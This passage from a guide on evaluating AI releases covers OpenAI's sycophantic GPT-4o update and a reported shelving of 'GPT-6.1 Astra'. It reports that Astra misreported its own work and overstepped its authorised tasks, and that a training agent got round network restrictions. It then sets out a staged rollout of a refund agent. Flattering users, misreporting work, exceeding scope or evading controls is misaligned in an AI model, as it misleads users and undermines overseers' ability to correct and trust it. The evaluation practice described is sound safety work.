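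The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good offline and A/B results and chose to launch.

The release reached everyone on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

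OpenAI's A/B test measured things such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People can like a flattering answer that is bad for them, so those measures could not establish that users were better off. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. A model trained to earn approval would probably score well on approval whether or not it had become more helpful.

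OpenAI also found that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have caused the problem. The results for the separate changes therefore did not cover the version that users received.

People who favour case-by-case judgement can point out that the testers noticed something no metric covered. A fixed gate built from OpenAI's existing measures would have passed the update. Gates cover only what someone thought of in advance, and a faulty test can block a good release. A gate can also hold up a release over a trivial detail. At MewDesign, an approval didn't count because it contained extra words, and the exact phrase arrived two hours later. Such a delay is a small nuisance for a test release but could be serious for an urgent repair.

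People who favour fixed gates can reply that judgement failed. OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the doubts and set them aside because the figures were good. A rule written beforehand to delay any launch with an unresolved objection from testers would have stopped the update. Rules also make it harder to lower the standard when a release date is close.

Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that people should have more power to stop a release than to approve one. A failed safety gate should stop a release automatically. People should also be able to stop a release for a reason that no gate covers, but they should not be able to waive a failed gate because they like the other results. If the gate itself is faulty, someone outside the project can repair it and rerun the test. Withdrawing a version that may be causing harm should require much less evidence than releasing one.

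OpenAI moved in this direction by promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. But one failure doesn't show how reliable testers' doubts are. To find out, OpenAI would need to record their opinions before every launch, including the ones that went well. If testers find half of all good updates "slightly off", delaying each one would be expensive, and the company would do better to turn each doubt into a specific test.

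### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The model did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

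Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another way, becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

Persistence supports the claim that an agent can do its tasks, but not the claim that it rarely takes forbidden actions, and it could make those actions more common. Inaccurate reports from the agent also weaken other evidence, because users who believe them will rate the agent too highly and can't correct actions they don't know about. OpenAI intended the model for complex work with less human help, so users would have had fewer chances to catch such actions before they took effect.

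Mint also reports that an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September, and that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident may be a reason for stricter controls at OpenAI, but it isn't a test result for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Holding the model back was reasonable on the reported facts. Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was, because the reports give no failure rates or thresholds. No one will observe what the model would have done with real users in October, either. An unnecessary delay leaves much less evidence of the mistake than a bad release, which produces complaints.

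The decision is also a poor test of the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o. Stopping was easier to justify in 2026 because the measurements themselves were bad, whereas in 2025 they were good and the testers had vague doubts.

### When the evidence disagrees

Conflicting results often show what to investigate next. It is a mistake to rely on only the most favourable one or to take a midpoint between them.

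| What the team finds | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay passes but live trials fail | The replay used the old model's requests, or the sandbox is faulty | Run A in the same sandbox. If A passes, find the step where B goes wrong |
| Live trials pass but replay fails | The recording is out of date, or B skips a step that the tests don't check | Inspect the first mismatch, then make a new recording or add a check |
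| Tests improve but users don't | The score measures the wrong thing, the judge favours B, or the A/B test is too small | Check the A/B interval, then have people grade both versions' answers without knowing which is which |
| Users' ratings improve but tests don't | The tests miss something customers value, or customers like something that harms them | Follow repeat contacts and payments, and read a random sample of conversations |
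| Service results improve without an experiment | Easier tickets, a change of season, or more hand-offs of hard cases | Return a random group of customers to A, or compare with a group that never switched |
| The agent reports success but the ledger doesn't | A delay, a lost request or a false report | Check again after the normal delay, then trace the request |
| The figures look good but testers are uneasy | A behaviour that nobody measured, or an unfamiliar style | Write a test for the specific worry before releasing |
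| Misbehaviour is commoner in service than in simulation | An unrealistic simulation, or different customers | Simulate A on its own past conversations and compare with its known rate |

When results disagree, a fault in the test is often the easiest explanation to check. Repeating the test won't help if the disagreement comes from what it measures.

### The decision on the refund agent

The refund team can now decide about B. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

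B completes more live tasks than A and passes all 40 recorded incidents. But in the simulation on old conversations, B makes more than twice as many forbidden refund promises as A, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The team holds back B's release, although its average score is higher than A's, and rewrites the part of the prompt that explains the refund policy.

The result is a new version, B2, so the team discards the evidence from B's simulations and live trials. The cut-point tests would still hold because the refund tool hasn't changed, but the team reruns them because they take only seconds.

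| Evidence | Result for B2 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay of 200 traces | All match | The harness still handles these recorded runs |
| Cut-point replay of 40 incidents | All pass | The known faults in the tools have not returned |
| Simulation on 10,000 openings | 38 forbidden promises, against 40 for A | A rise of more than about 15 per 10,000 is unlikely |
| 200 live tasks, five trials each | 84% succeed, against 79% for A (gain of 2 to 8 points) | B2 is better at these tasks |
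| 3,000 attempts to provoke a forbidden refund | No payment goes out | B2 probably fails on fewer than 0.1% of such attempts |
| Ledger check of 600 test refunds | All reached the right account | B2's reports of payment are reliable in the sandbox |
| Shadow run on 2,000 live tickets | No crashes, and staff find no forbidden refund requests | B2 can handle current tickets up to its first reply |
| A's record in service | 60% resolved, one wrong payment per 10,000 tickets | A baseline, but nothing about B2 |

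Nothing in the table shows that customers are better off with B2, so the team doesn't release it to everyone. It does have enough evidence for a staged experiment. The refund tool blocks any payment above $100 without a person's approval, the team can return to A within an hour, and a daily ledger check finds wrong payments. The team assigns customers at random and writes down the rules before it starts:

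| Stage | Customers on B2 | Length | Return to A if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | One week | Any refund above $100 goes out without approval, or B2's hand-off rate is over five points higher than A's |
| 2 | 50% | Two weeks, plus one to wait for repeat contacts | Either of those happens, or B2 makes six wrong payments of $100 or less |
| 3 | 95% | Eight weeks | The limits on large refunds or hand-offs fail, or the gain in resolution turns into a clear loss |

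B2 moves from the second stage to the third only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in resolution is above zero. Otherwise A stays. Nobody may edit B2 during the test. The support manager may stop the test at any time for a reason that isn't on the list, but only someone outside the project may restart it.

One large unapproved refund is enough to stop the test because the tool should make such a payment impossible. Small mistakes need a different rule because A makes them too. If B2 is as accurate as A, it will make about two wrong payments in the 20,000 tickets it handles in the second stage, so stopping at the first would end the test 86% of the time. The test instead stops at six, which B2 would reach by chance only about 2% of the time. This rule would stop B2 81% of the time if its true error rate were four times A's, but only 21% of the time if it were double. The team accepts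 that the rule would usually miss a doubled rate because each of these mistakes costs at most $100 and the ledger check finds it within a day.

The first stage finishes without a stop. In the second, B2 resolves 62.1% of its tickets and A resolves 60.0%. The gain is 2.1 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 3.2 after allowing for customers who write in more than once. B2 makes three wrong payments and A makes two, which is too few to compare. The team moves B2 to 95% of customers and records that it resolves more tickets than A, but not that it is safer with money.

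In the fifth week of the last stage, the provider announces a replacement for B2's model. The team starts a new manifest, and B2 becomes the version that the next candidate has to beat.
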